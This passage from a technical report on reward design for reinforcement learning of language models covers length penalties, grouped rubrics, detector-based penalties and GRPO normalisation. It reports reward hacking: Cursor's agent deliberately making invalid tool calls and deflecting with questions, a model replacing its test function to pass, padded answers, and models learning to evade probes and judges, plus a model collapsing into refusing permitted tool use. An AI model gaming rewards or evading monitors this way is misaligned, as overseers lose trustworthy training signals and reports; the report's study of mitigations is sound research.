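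LinkedIn's summariser went well below its target in this way, and an experiment on long documents had a similar result. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about documents, rewarding it for the share of rubric criteria it met. They then added a penalty that started at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and rose until it cancelled the whole reward at 16,000. The score below is the percentage of test tasks on which the model met every criterion.

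| Training | Score | Median reasoning tokens | Median answer tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.80 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Rubric reward | 24.60 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Rubric reward with length penalty | 20.91 | 4,012 | 1,754 |

The penalty turned a gain of 1.8 points into a loss of 1.9. The median trace ended at half the length where the penalty began. The researchers suggest that the penalty hurt tasks that need many reasoning steps. The penalty also breaks the range rule by a wide margin, because it can cancel the whole reward and so outweigh any criterion. The median trace was already close to 8,000 tokens before reinforcement learning, so the penalty probably affected many rollouts from the start.

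The researchers had good reason to try the length penalty, because without it the model wrote much more and failed about 2% more often on criteria about avoiding made-up content. The comparison appears to rest on one run per reward, so the exact size of the increase in failures is uncertain.

A single target also doesn't suit all prompts, since an outage with ten open problems needs a longer summary than one with two. Li and colleagues tested fixed limits on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the AIME problems, the model scored 32.5 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 34.8 with a limit of 8,000, against 41.0 with no length term. On MATH-500, the three scores were within about a point of each other. A designer who has complete reference responses can set each prompt's target somewhat above the length of its reference.

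### A minimum verdict with an adjustable length weight

Instead of guessing λ, a designer can state the lowest acceptable average verdict, v, and let training find the weight:

minimise the average of L, subject to the average of V being at least v

The usual method keeps the weighted sum as the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average verdict is above v and lowering it when the average falls below v. The designer then sets v, which has a plain meaning, such as 90% accuracy, and doesn't need to decide how much accuracy to trade for fewer tokens.

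An average does not show how the losses are spread across summaries. With v = 0.75, the incident summariser can meet the requirement by leaving one checked fact out of every summary. It can also include all four facts in three quarters of its summaries and leave the rest empty. Both average 60 tokens, so the formula scores them equally. A designer who needs every summary to be usable has to apply the minimum to each response, which reintroduces the gate.

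*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* combines an adjustable weight with the correct-only reward. Its method, ACOER, multiplies the weight by 1.02 at each update unless average accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over the last 100 steps, in which case it multiplies the weight by 0.95. At those rates the weight takes 35 updates to double and 14 to halve. ACOER also measures length against a budget set at 85% of the average length of recent correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens.

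On MATH-500, this method reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, nearly matching the untrained model with 62% fewer tokens. But accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, while rising by about a point on each of the three levels below. A rule based only on average accuracy can't correct for this kind of loss.

Another weakness is that its trigger compares accuracy with recent accuracy instead of a fixed minimum, so a decline of 1.9 points every 100 steps would never set it off. Comparing against the starting model's accuracy would catch such a decline. The evidence comes from one small model, and the experiment introduced the adjustable weight, the moving budget and a new bonus formula together, so it doesn't show which of them prevented the collapse.

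### A charge that flattens out

For coding agents, a fixed charge per token creates a different problem. A hard repair may need hundreds of tool calls, and a charge large enough to matter on a quick edit would overwhelm the verdict on a long one. Cursor uses a penalty that rises more and more slowly:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x measures the agent's effort as a weighted combination that includes thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls and their outputs, tokens in the final message, and the numbers of tool calls and turns. Each further unit of effort adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, an amount that starts at 1 and falls as x grows. The constants k and q set how quickly the penalty curve flattens.

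With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1):

| Effort x | Penalty C(x) | Cost of a further unit, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

The first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while going from 96 to 99 adds about 0.3. Cursor reasons that a developer notices a wasted step more on a simple request than in a long session. The company credits penalties like this with teaching the agent efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel.

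The choice of q determines whether the range rule can hold. When q is 1 or less, the penalty grows without limit, though ever more slowly. When q is greater than 1, the penalty never exceeds 1/(k(q − 1)), so a designer can fix its range in advance. With q = 2 the formula reduces to x/(1 + kx), and k = 5 keeps it below 0.2. If x is 0.002 per token, the complete incident summary then loses 0.109 and the version with four checked facts loses 0.089. Under this penalty, dropping a checked fact never raises the score, but dropping the two unchecked statements still does.

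The same applies to an agent's unchecked work. Cursor's measure of effort includes tool output, so an agent can lower its penalty by reading fewer files or skipping a final review of its own changes. If the verdict doesn't depend on that work, the agent still gains by skipping it, though the flattening curve makes the gain smaller.

### Criteria that must hold together

The verdict may itself be a sum of many criteria, and then a model can make up for missing an important one by meeting several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether this is what damages medical answers under rubric training. Its method, ProRubric, takes a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria and sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if the response meets all of its criteria:

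R = Σ wₖ·sₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if every criterion in group k holds and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the total weight of the group's criteria. A language model also rewrites each group as one short description that ends with a failure clause. This clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains.

When criteria are grouped, meeting an easy one adds almost no reward if the model usually fails the others. Suppose three criteria are worth 0.2 each. In a weighted sum, a response gains 0.2 by meeting one of them, whether or not it meets the others. If they are grouped, the response gets 0.6 for meeting all three and nothing otherwise, so meeting one adds, on average, 0.6 times the probability of meeting the other two. That is 0.49 if the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, independently, and 0.02 if it meets each 20% of the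 time.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards, three runs for each, and gave the resulting models two scores. The rubric score uses criteria written for each medical case, the same kind used in the training reward. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

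| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric score | Average characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria weighted up | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
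| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Under the weighted sum, the rubric score rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model at intervals, they found that most of the fall came early, with appropriateness dropping from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, while the ProRubric model wrote 5,300 and met both.

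Making answers 42% shorter hardly changed appropriateness, which matters to anyone hoping a length penalty will repair a rubric reward. However, the researchers shortened the answers by halving the maximum response length, not by adding a per-token penalty. A hard limit doesn't favour shorter answers among those that fit within it, so a length term might have done better or worse. All the runs in the table also had a mild penalty on responses over 4,096 tokens. The average answer of 11,700 characters is probably below that threshold, so the penalty would have affected only the longest answers.

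The table also shows that strict grouping isn't essential. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well as ProRubric. So did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group, with an appropriateness score of 36.3. None of these three rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as scores varied between runs.

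Putting all the criteria into a single group brought appropriateness to 36.9 but lowered the rubric score to 33.5. About two thirds of the groups of rollouts then received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports a related problem. When half of the reward depended on meeting every criterion at once, the score was 22.80 both before and after reinforcement learning.

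ProRubric still scores far below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material can raise the reward, and the trained model's answers are three times as long as the untrained model's. The paper describes this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that meet few of the case-specific criteria. When two judges compared the answers without a rubric, leaving out ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in 67% of comparisons, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

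Those judges, like the ones that produced the scores in the table, are language models. On a separate set of answers labeled by physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the measured damage depends heavily on the judge. When the judge was a model from the same family as the training grader, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. All three judges ranked ProRubric above the weighted sum.

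Two other results suggest simpler repairs. Adding one fixed criterion to every checklist, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping did, and to 43.1 under ProRubric. Some of the gain was to be expected, because this criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best of six responses, as scored by a rubric, gave 66.3, above the untrained model, but the fine-tuned model lost five to six points on a set of medical exam questions and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

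The damage also depends on the kind of task. On a common set of four general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in all four kinds of task.

When a reward has a length term, grouping can protect a checked fact that has a small weight. Suppose the fact about European customers adds only 0.03 to the reward and takes 20 tokens. In a weighted sum at λ = 0.002, the length term subtracts 0.04 for those tokens, so the model gets a higher reward by dropping the fact. If the fact belongs to a group, dropping it loses the whole group's weight. The smallest loss in the range rule is then the weight of the lightest group instead of the lightest criterion.

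The same mechanism can also favor an empty summary over a partly correct one. If the model can't work out what caused the outage, the group of four facts fails, and the other three facts earn no reward. The length term still subtracts 0.04 for each, so a summary with three correct facts scores −0.12 and an empty one scores 0. In the ProRubric experiments the length penalty was too mild to test this. A designer who wants both features can apply the length penalty only when a response completes the group, so that a partial summary and an empty one both score 0. Smaller groups also help, because a missing fact then cancels the reward for fewer others.

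## Adding penalties and scoring every outcome

All these formulas apply the same rule to every response. When designers notice a particular bad behavior, they often keep the formula and subtract a penalty from the reward for responses that show it. A model can avoid the penalty by changing the form of the behavior, or by ending its run in a way that nobody thought to score.

### A price on one behaviour

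A targeted penalty subtracts an amount p whenever a detector finds one named behaviour. Suppose the detector flags a share t of the responses that show the behaviour and a share f of those that don't. The behaviour then loses p·t on average, and everything else loses p·f. If the behaviour would otherwise gain G on average, the penalty makes it unprofitable when

p × (t − f) > G

In the incident summary, a model that couldn't identify the cause gained 0.01 on average by adding a sentence listing several possible causes. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the summaries with such a list and 10% of the others. Any penalty p above about 0.014 then removes the gain. At p = 0.1, a summary with a list loses 0.08 on average and one without a list loses 0.01.

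That 0.01 would do little harm if false alarms were random, but they are more likely on good responses that resemble the target, such as a summary that correctly reports that engineers are still investigating two causes. If the detector flags that sentence every time, the sentence loses 0.1, more than twice the length penalty for its 20 tokens, and training removes it.

The model can also switch to an exploit the penalty doesn't cover. Instead of listing causes, it can state one likely cause as a fact. If this takes eight tokens and is right one time in ten, it adds 0.025 to the average verdict, while the length penalty subtracts 0.016, and a detector for lists doesn't flag it. The reader is worse off than with a list, because a single guess looks like a finding.

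A designer has to choose the size of the penalty, the threshold at which the detector fires, whether the deduction is fixed or grows with the offence, and what kind of detector to use. A larger penalty or a lower threshold stops more of the behaviour, but a larger penalty makes each false alarm do more harm and a lower threshold makes false alarms more common. Unlike a fixed deduction, a graded one rewards partial improvement. A programmed rule catches only the forms of the behaviour it specifies, while a language model may recognise new ones but makes errors that training can exploit. ProRubric's failure clauses work like large fixed penalties with a language model as the detector.

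Penalties suit exploits that leave something visible in the response. Detecting missing content would require the same list or source that a grader would use to check for that content directly.

### An empty reasoning trace

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, train agents to use tools safely. For each task, a language model writes yes-or-no criteria on up to four subjects: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its reply is safe and whether it helps the user. The weighted share of criteria met on each subject becomes a score from −1 to 1, and a weighted average of these gives the rubric score. The reward is

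R = rubric score − 0.6 × [the final reasoning trace is empty], if the run finishes

R = −0.5, if it does not

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers added the 0.6 because a model might drop its reasoning altogether as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. On this scale, 0.6 is worth as much as 30% of the criteria. The check is a simple rule that should rarely raise a false alarm, but it is also narrow, since one sentence of filler makes the trace non-empty.

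Loye and colleagues give every unfinished run a fixed score of −0.5 because a rubric can't grade it reliably. These runs have usually reached the token limit. A finished run that meets a quarter of its criteria also scores −0.5, so an agent that would meet fewer gets a higher reward if it keeps writing until it runs out of tokens. The designer could remove this incentive by giving unfinished runs −1.6, the lowest score for a finished run, but this would also penalize an agent that was doing well when it reached the limit.

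With this reward, Qwen3-8B's average rate of unsafe behaviour on four benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its function-calling score fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The paper's main ablations remove the four subjects one at a time but keep the 0.6 deduction, so they support the reward as a whole but don't show how much the deduction contributed.

### Early answers and misplaced reasoning

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of markers and the letter of the answer between another. Earlier work had found that models trained this way sometimes put a bare answer in the reasoning section or wrote their reasoning outside it. The reward subtracts a penalty for each:

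R = 1.0 × B − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structure

B is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published definition gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format.

P_answer depends on an embedding model, which converts texts into vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. The detector compares the reasoning section with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is" and takes the highest similarity, S. If S is above a threshold, P_answer equals S; otherwise it is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the deduction from the reward jumps from 0 to 0.25 at the threshold, then rises with S to at most 0.5. P_structure is a fixed amount that applies when too many words, for example more than 50, come before the reasoning section.

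Each penalty has a foreseeable weakness. Sound reasoning often ends by stating the answer, so a short, valid explanation may look like an early answer. The second detector counts only words before the reasoning section, so a model can put its reasoning after that section without being penalized.

The results were mixed. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties, on 200 questions from each set.

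| Model | Questions | Violations, without penalties | Violations, with penalties | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Other health questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Other health questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The Llama model broke the rules more often with the penalties than without them on questions unlike those in training, and it answered fewer of those questions correctly. The violation rates also come from the same detectors as the penalties, so a model that had switched to a form of either behaviour that the detectors miss would appear to have improved. Bin Tarek and Beheshti asked two language models to rate reward hacking independently, but their ratings showed almost no agreement. A penalty needs a separate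 measure of success, such as having people read a sample of responses.

### Padded lists of emotion words

The emotion-naming model in *AffectGPT-RL* padded its answers because extra synonyms didn't affect its score. The scorer groups words with similar meanings, then calculates an F1 score, which balances the share of predicted groups that are correct against the share of reference groups that the answer includes.

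The researchers tried three factors that multiply this score. With n emotion words in the answer and m in the reference, each factor is 1 when n is at most m. For longer lists the factors are:

- **Strict:** 1 / (n − m + 1)
- **Middle:** m / n
- **Loose:** log m / log n

Suppose the reference contains three emotions, each in its own group. The score for some possible answers is then:

| Answer | No penalty | Strict | Middle | Loose |
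| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three right, three synonyms of them | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Three right, one wrong | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Two right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three factors stopped the long lists. In repeated runs, the models scored 67.7 with the strict factor, 68.1 with the middle one and 68.0 with the loose one. These scores were only slightly lower than the 68.4 from a single run without a penalty. But the strict factor made the reward deteriorate during training, and the researchers recommend the other two.

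The table suggests that the strict factor is a poor way to penalize padding. Under it, an answer with one right emotion scores higher than an answer with all three right and one wrong, so a model that is unsure how many emotions to name does better by naming too few. The middle and loose factors have a milder version of this problem, since both score two right emotions above three right and one wrong.

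The loose factor is also flawed when the reference contains only one emotion. Because log 1 is 0, adding a second word reduces the score to zero, while the strict factor would only halve it. A designer can find such errors by calculating the penalty for the smallest and largest cases before training.

### Outcomes without a score

Suppose a task succeeds 30% of the time, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Trying is worth

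0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

on average. If a run that ends in an error scores 0, causing an error is worth 0.4 more than trying. This is true to some degree of every task the model completes less than half the time, which includes the hard tasks it most needs to practise.

Discarding runs can have a similar effect, because training makes failed attempts less likely but never penalises a discarded run. The size of the effect depends on what the algorithm compares each reward with. If GRPO calculates the group mean from the remaining runs, their advantages sum to zero, so the update favours successful attempts over failed ones without discouraging attempts in general. If the algorithm compares rewards with an average over many tasks, most attempts at a hard task fall below it, so attempts become rarer and the discarded outcome more common.

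Discarding a run is safest when the model can't cause the outcome, as when a server fails. Outcomes the model can cause should have a score.

That score also determines when the model gives up. If declining a task scores s, trying has the higher average reward when the chance of success is above (1 + s)/2. At s = 0, the model should try only tasks it would complete more than half the time. At s = −0.6, the threshold is 20%, and at s = −1, the model should try any task it has some chance of completing.

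### Two cases from production

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on real use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before releasing the next version. A full cycle takes about five hours. They report two exploits, each of which let the model avoid a bad score.

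The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded runs with invalid tool calls. The model learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded run could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these runs and treating the invalid calls as negative examples.

The second was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made to the user's code, and a model that wrote no code got no penalty for bad code. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking another question never became worse than editing. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor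 noticed the change in monitoring and altered the reward function until the rate stabilised, though the article doesn't include the new formula.

The reward could have scored the broken calls from the start, because an invalid call is always a failure. A clarifying question is sometimes the best response, so a fixed penalty would punish good questions along with evasive ones. One option is to score the whole conversation and subtract a small penalty for each question, so that a useful question is rewarded through the better edit that follows.

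Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use, because users who are trying to get work done notice when the agent doesn't help. That is plausible for many exploits, but only if users' reactions affect the reward. Cursor discarded the runs with broken calls, so any complaints about them had no effect on training.

According to the technical report on Composer 2, the model also began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments during training, and at times it used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor doesn't say what caused either change. It watches for new behaviours and adds rewards or penalties in response, including a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

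### Penalising or dropping flagged rollouts

Once a detector flags a rollout, the designer can lower its reward or remove it from the update. *Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model, Qwen3-4B, could replace the function that tested its code with one that always passed. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of responses. After 200 training steps with no safeguard, it passed this way without solving the problem in about 79% of responses.

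The penalty in these experiments equalled the reward for a correct solution. With a detector that was always right, penalizing flagged rollouts and dropping them both worked, and the trained models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with dropping. In the dropping runs, the model kept replacing the test function in responses whose code was also correct. The detector didn't count these as hacks, so dropping did nothing to discourage replacing the function, which sometimes led to a hack.

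The researchers then used less accurate detectors, with three training runs for each setting:

- **A probe**, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate during the penalty runs. No run hacked with the penalty, and one did with dropping.
- **A language model judge** was only about 50% accurate during training, although it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. The penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three runs with dropping hacked.
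- **A simulated detector** took the correct labels and flipped 10% of them at random. One of the three penalty runs hacked.

Across all the detectors, hacking ended above 20% in four runs that dropped rollouts and one that penalised them. At the same detector accuracy, models trained by dropping rollouts solved about 2.3 percentage points more programming problems than models trained by penalising them. Less accurate detectors reduced programming performance under both methods because they penalised or removed more good solutions. There were so few runs per setting that the comparison between methods is suggestive at best.

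Dropping rollouts also has a weakness that grows during training. If the detector removes more than half of the rollouts, the few hacks it misses make up a large part of what remains and strongly influence the update. Designers who drop rollouts should therefore track how many the detector removes.

The penalty failed in one run because it was too small. A correct solution earned 3 points and acceptable formatting 0.5. A hack that a 90% accurate detector caught nine times in ten earned

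0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. A penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would bring the hack down to −0.1, but each false alarm would also take 4 points from an honest response.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares the same 0.8 with the reward for an honest attempt. If the success rate is about 35% and the detector wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, honesty earns about 1.25 and is the better choice. By the inequality at the start of this section, it stops being the better choice when the success rate falls below 20%. This fits the paper's finding that adding easier problems to the training set reduced hacking both with and without a detector.

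In their experiments, however, which used ten runs per setting, simple penalties from realistic detectors (a probe or a judge) failed to prevent hacking in most runs. Penalties from simulated detectors with random errors worked as well or better, even when those detectors were no more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, whereas a real detector's errors become more common during training, as the weak grader's false credits did. In the inequality, t falls during training, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may later be too small.

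The probe in *Steering RL Training* may have done better because it was trained on hacks from the same environment, while Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other data. When they trained a probe on hacks from three of their own runs, it suppressed hacking even in new runs, although the model's internal representations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. They also found that interventions that affected the reward more strongly suppressed more hacking but more often taught the model to evade the detector. Increasing p therefore does not reliably compensate for a weak detector.

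All of this evidence comes from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off. But Wong and colleagues also applied their findings to two other tasks, medical chat and short biographies, and some of the resulting designs reduced hacking to its level before training. For a first design, penalties seem the better choice when the detector catches nearly all hacks and raises few false alarms. Dropping flagged rollouts is an option when false alarms would be harmful and the detector flags only a small share of rollouts, but not when the model could avoid a bad score by getting flagged.

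### Outcomes that need a score

Before training, the designer should produce an example of each outcome below, run it through the actual reward code and compare its score with that of an honest attempt that fails.

| Outcome | How it becomes a refuge | Suggested score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | With R = V − λL, an empty response scores 0 and a wrong answer scores less than 0. | At or below the worst possible attempt. For the incident summary with a limit of 200 tokens, this is −0.4. |
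| Truncated | A fixed score can be higher than the score of a bad finished response. | No higher than a failed finished response, with a limit generous enough that good runs rarely reach it. |
| Refused | If most training requests are harmful, refusing everything earns a high average reward. | Full credit where refusal is right and a failing score where it isn't, with enough harmless requests to make the difference matter. |
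| Malformed | The code skips responses it can't read, or the formula has no case for them. | The same as a failure for an invalid tool call. A right answer in the wrong format needs its own explicit value. |
| Deferred | A question or a promise to continue later avoids the risk of a bad attempt. | A value s chosen from the success rate above which the model should try, or a score for the whole conversation. |

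Some developers prefer to drop truncated rollouts from training. Cursor cites one study in which dropping them made responses clearer and more accurate on short and medium-length reasoning tasks but helped little on the longest ones, and another in which it made responses grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept these rollouts.

In one comparison, Loye and colleagues trained three models with a simpler reward that gave a score of 1 for refusing a harmful request without using a tool. Harmful requests made up 85% of the *RUBAS* training set. One of the models, GLM-4.7-Flash, fell from 68.4% to 0% on the function-calling test. Loye and colleagues attribute the collapse to coarse feedback and this model's sensitivity to the reward, but the large share of tasks on which refusal earned full marks may also have contributed. The model's average rate of unsafe behaviour fell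 from 37.1% to 24.6%, so it looked better than before on safety alone.

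## Normalising and weighting the terms

The length weights and penalties discussed so far are in units of reward, but GRPO converts rewards into advantages before it updates the model, and the conversion rate differs between groups of rollouts. A length weight can therefore influence training much more than its size suggests, while another term may have almost no effect.

### Why the length weight can cancel

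Suppose all the rollouts for a prompt get the same verdict V. Rollout i then has a reward of V − λLᵢ, the group's mean reward is V − λ·mean(L), and the standard deviation is λ·std(L). The advantage is

Aᵢ = (λ·mean(L) − λLᵢ) / (λ·std(L)) = (mean(L) − Lᵢ) / std(L)

so λ cancels. Take four incident summaries that all contain the four checked facts:

| Tokens | Advantage, λ = 0.0001 | Advantage, λ = 0.01 | No division, λ = 0.0001 | No division, λ = 0.01 |
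| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +0.002 | +0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −0.002 | −0.2 |

Without the division by the standard deviation, λ controls the size of the advantages again. Cursor omits this division. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, as also omitting it.

Some implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This restores the effect of λ only when λ·std(L) is about as small as ε. With both λ and ε at 0.0001, the shortest summary's advantage is still +1.32.

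When the verdicts differ, λ does affect the advantages. In a group of the summaries with six, five, four and three statements, where only the three-statement summary lacks a checked fact, the complete summary's advantage is +0.56 at λ = 0.0001, +0.03 at λ = 0.002 and −1.53 at λ = 0.01.

An extra token lowers a rollout's advantage by about λ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the rollouts pass a right-or-wrong check, σ is about 0.5, and at λ = 0.0001 an extra token lowers the advantage by 0.0002. In the group where every summary passes, it lowers the advantage by 0.07, about 350 times as much. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of passing summaries, so the pressure to be brief grows during training even though λ stays the same.

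### The term that varies most

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each term affects the advantage when GRPO adds the terms first and normalises the sum. For large groups, the correlation between term i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ·σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of term i, σ is that of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of term i's covariances with the other terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, this is just σᵢ/σ. Two uncorrelated terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training mostly ignores the first.

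A term's range is therefore a poor guide to its influence. For example, a one-point format score has no effect in a group where every rollout receives it.

The covariance also matters when one of the terms is length, because summaries with more facts are usually longer. In the mixed group, the verdict's correlation with the advantage falls to zero at λ = 0.00625. Above that λ the correlation is negative, so the update tends to favour summaries with a lower verdict. The correlation reaches zero at half the λ at which the empty response starts to score highest.

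Adding the terms before normalising can also erase differences between combinations of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts and two terms, each worth 0 or 1. If the first rollout satisfies neither term, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second satisfies one term or both. (They use the sample standard deviation. The population standard deviation, used elsewhere in this report, would give −1 and +1 in both cases.) Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.5 when the second rollout satisfies one term and ±1 when it satisfies both.

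### Normalising each term separately

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at the chip company Nvidia, changes the order of the steps:

1. For each term, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that term's weight w and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation.

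In the example with two rollouts, satisfying one term now gives ±0.71 and satisfying both gives ±1.41. The third step keeps the size of the advantages stable as the designer adds terms, and some runs failed to learn without it.

Here are the first two steps for the mixed group, with a verdict weight of 1 and two possible length weights:

| Summary | Normalised verdict | Normalised brevity | Sum, length weight 1 | Sum, length weight 0.25 |
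| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six statements | +0.58 | −1.34 | −0.76 | +0.24 |
| Four checked, one unchecked | +0.58 | −0.45 | +0.13 | +0.47 |
| Four checked only | +0.58 | +0.45 | +1.02 | +0.69 |
| Three checked only | −1.73 | +1.34 | −0.39 | −1.40 |

λ has disappeared, because step 1 cancels it in every group. The weight w takes its place, and a weight of 1 is a heavy length term. It scores the complete summary below the one that lacks a checked fact, which the original λ of 0.002 never did. In this group, that λ corresponds to a w of about 0.41.

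The range rule for the length term doesn't carry over either, because it compares λ × L_max with the smallest loss of verdict that matters, and normalisation changes both. In this group, w must be below 0.86 to keep the complete summary ahead of the one with three facts, and the limit is different for other groups.

GDPO recovers less information than Liu and colleagues claim. With equal weights, it can't distinguish three rollouts that each satisfy exactly one of two terms, although Liu and colleagues say it would. For example, if the rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on the first term and 0, 0, 1 on the second, the two normalised terms are exact opposites and add up to zero for every rollout.

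### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averages over five runs were:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

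The 0% shows the risk of leaving out the division to restore λ. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. The difference in reward ranges probably contributed, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Division enlarges the format reward in groups where correctness ties, just as it enlarges the length term in a saturated group. Without division, the format reward stays small relative to the correctness reward in every group.

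In mathematics, the second reward was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. The AIME results were:

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

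GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models still did worse than before training. Across five sets of problems and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in four. It kept more responses under the limit in all 15.

Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models satisfied the length reward almost completely within about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell as they did so. Accuracy then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where the smallest model's correctness began to decline again after 400 steps.

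The third task was programming, with rewards for passing tests, staying under the length limit and running without errors. On CodeContests, both methods passed 65.6% of the tests, but GDPO had fewer overlong responses (15.8% against 19.3%) and fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%).

### A translator that stopped translating

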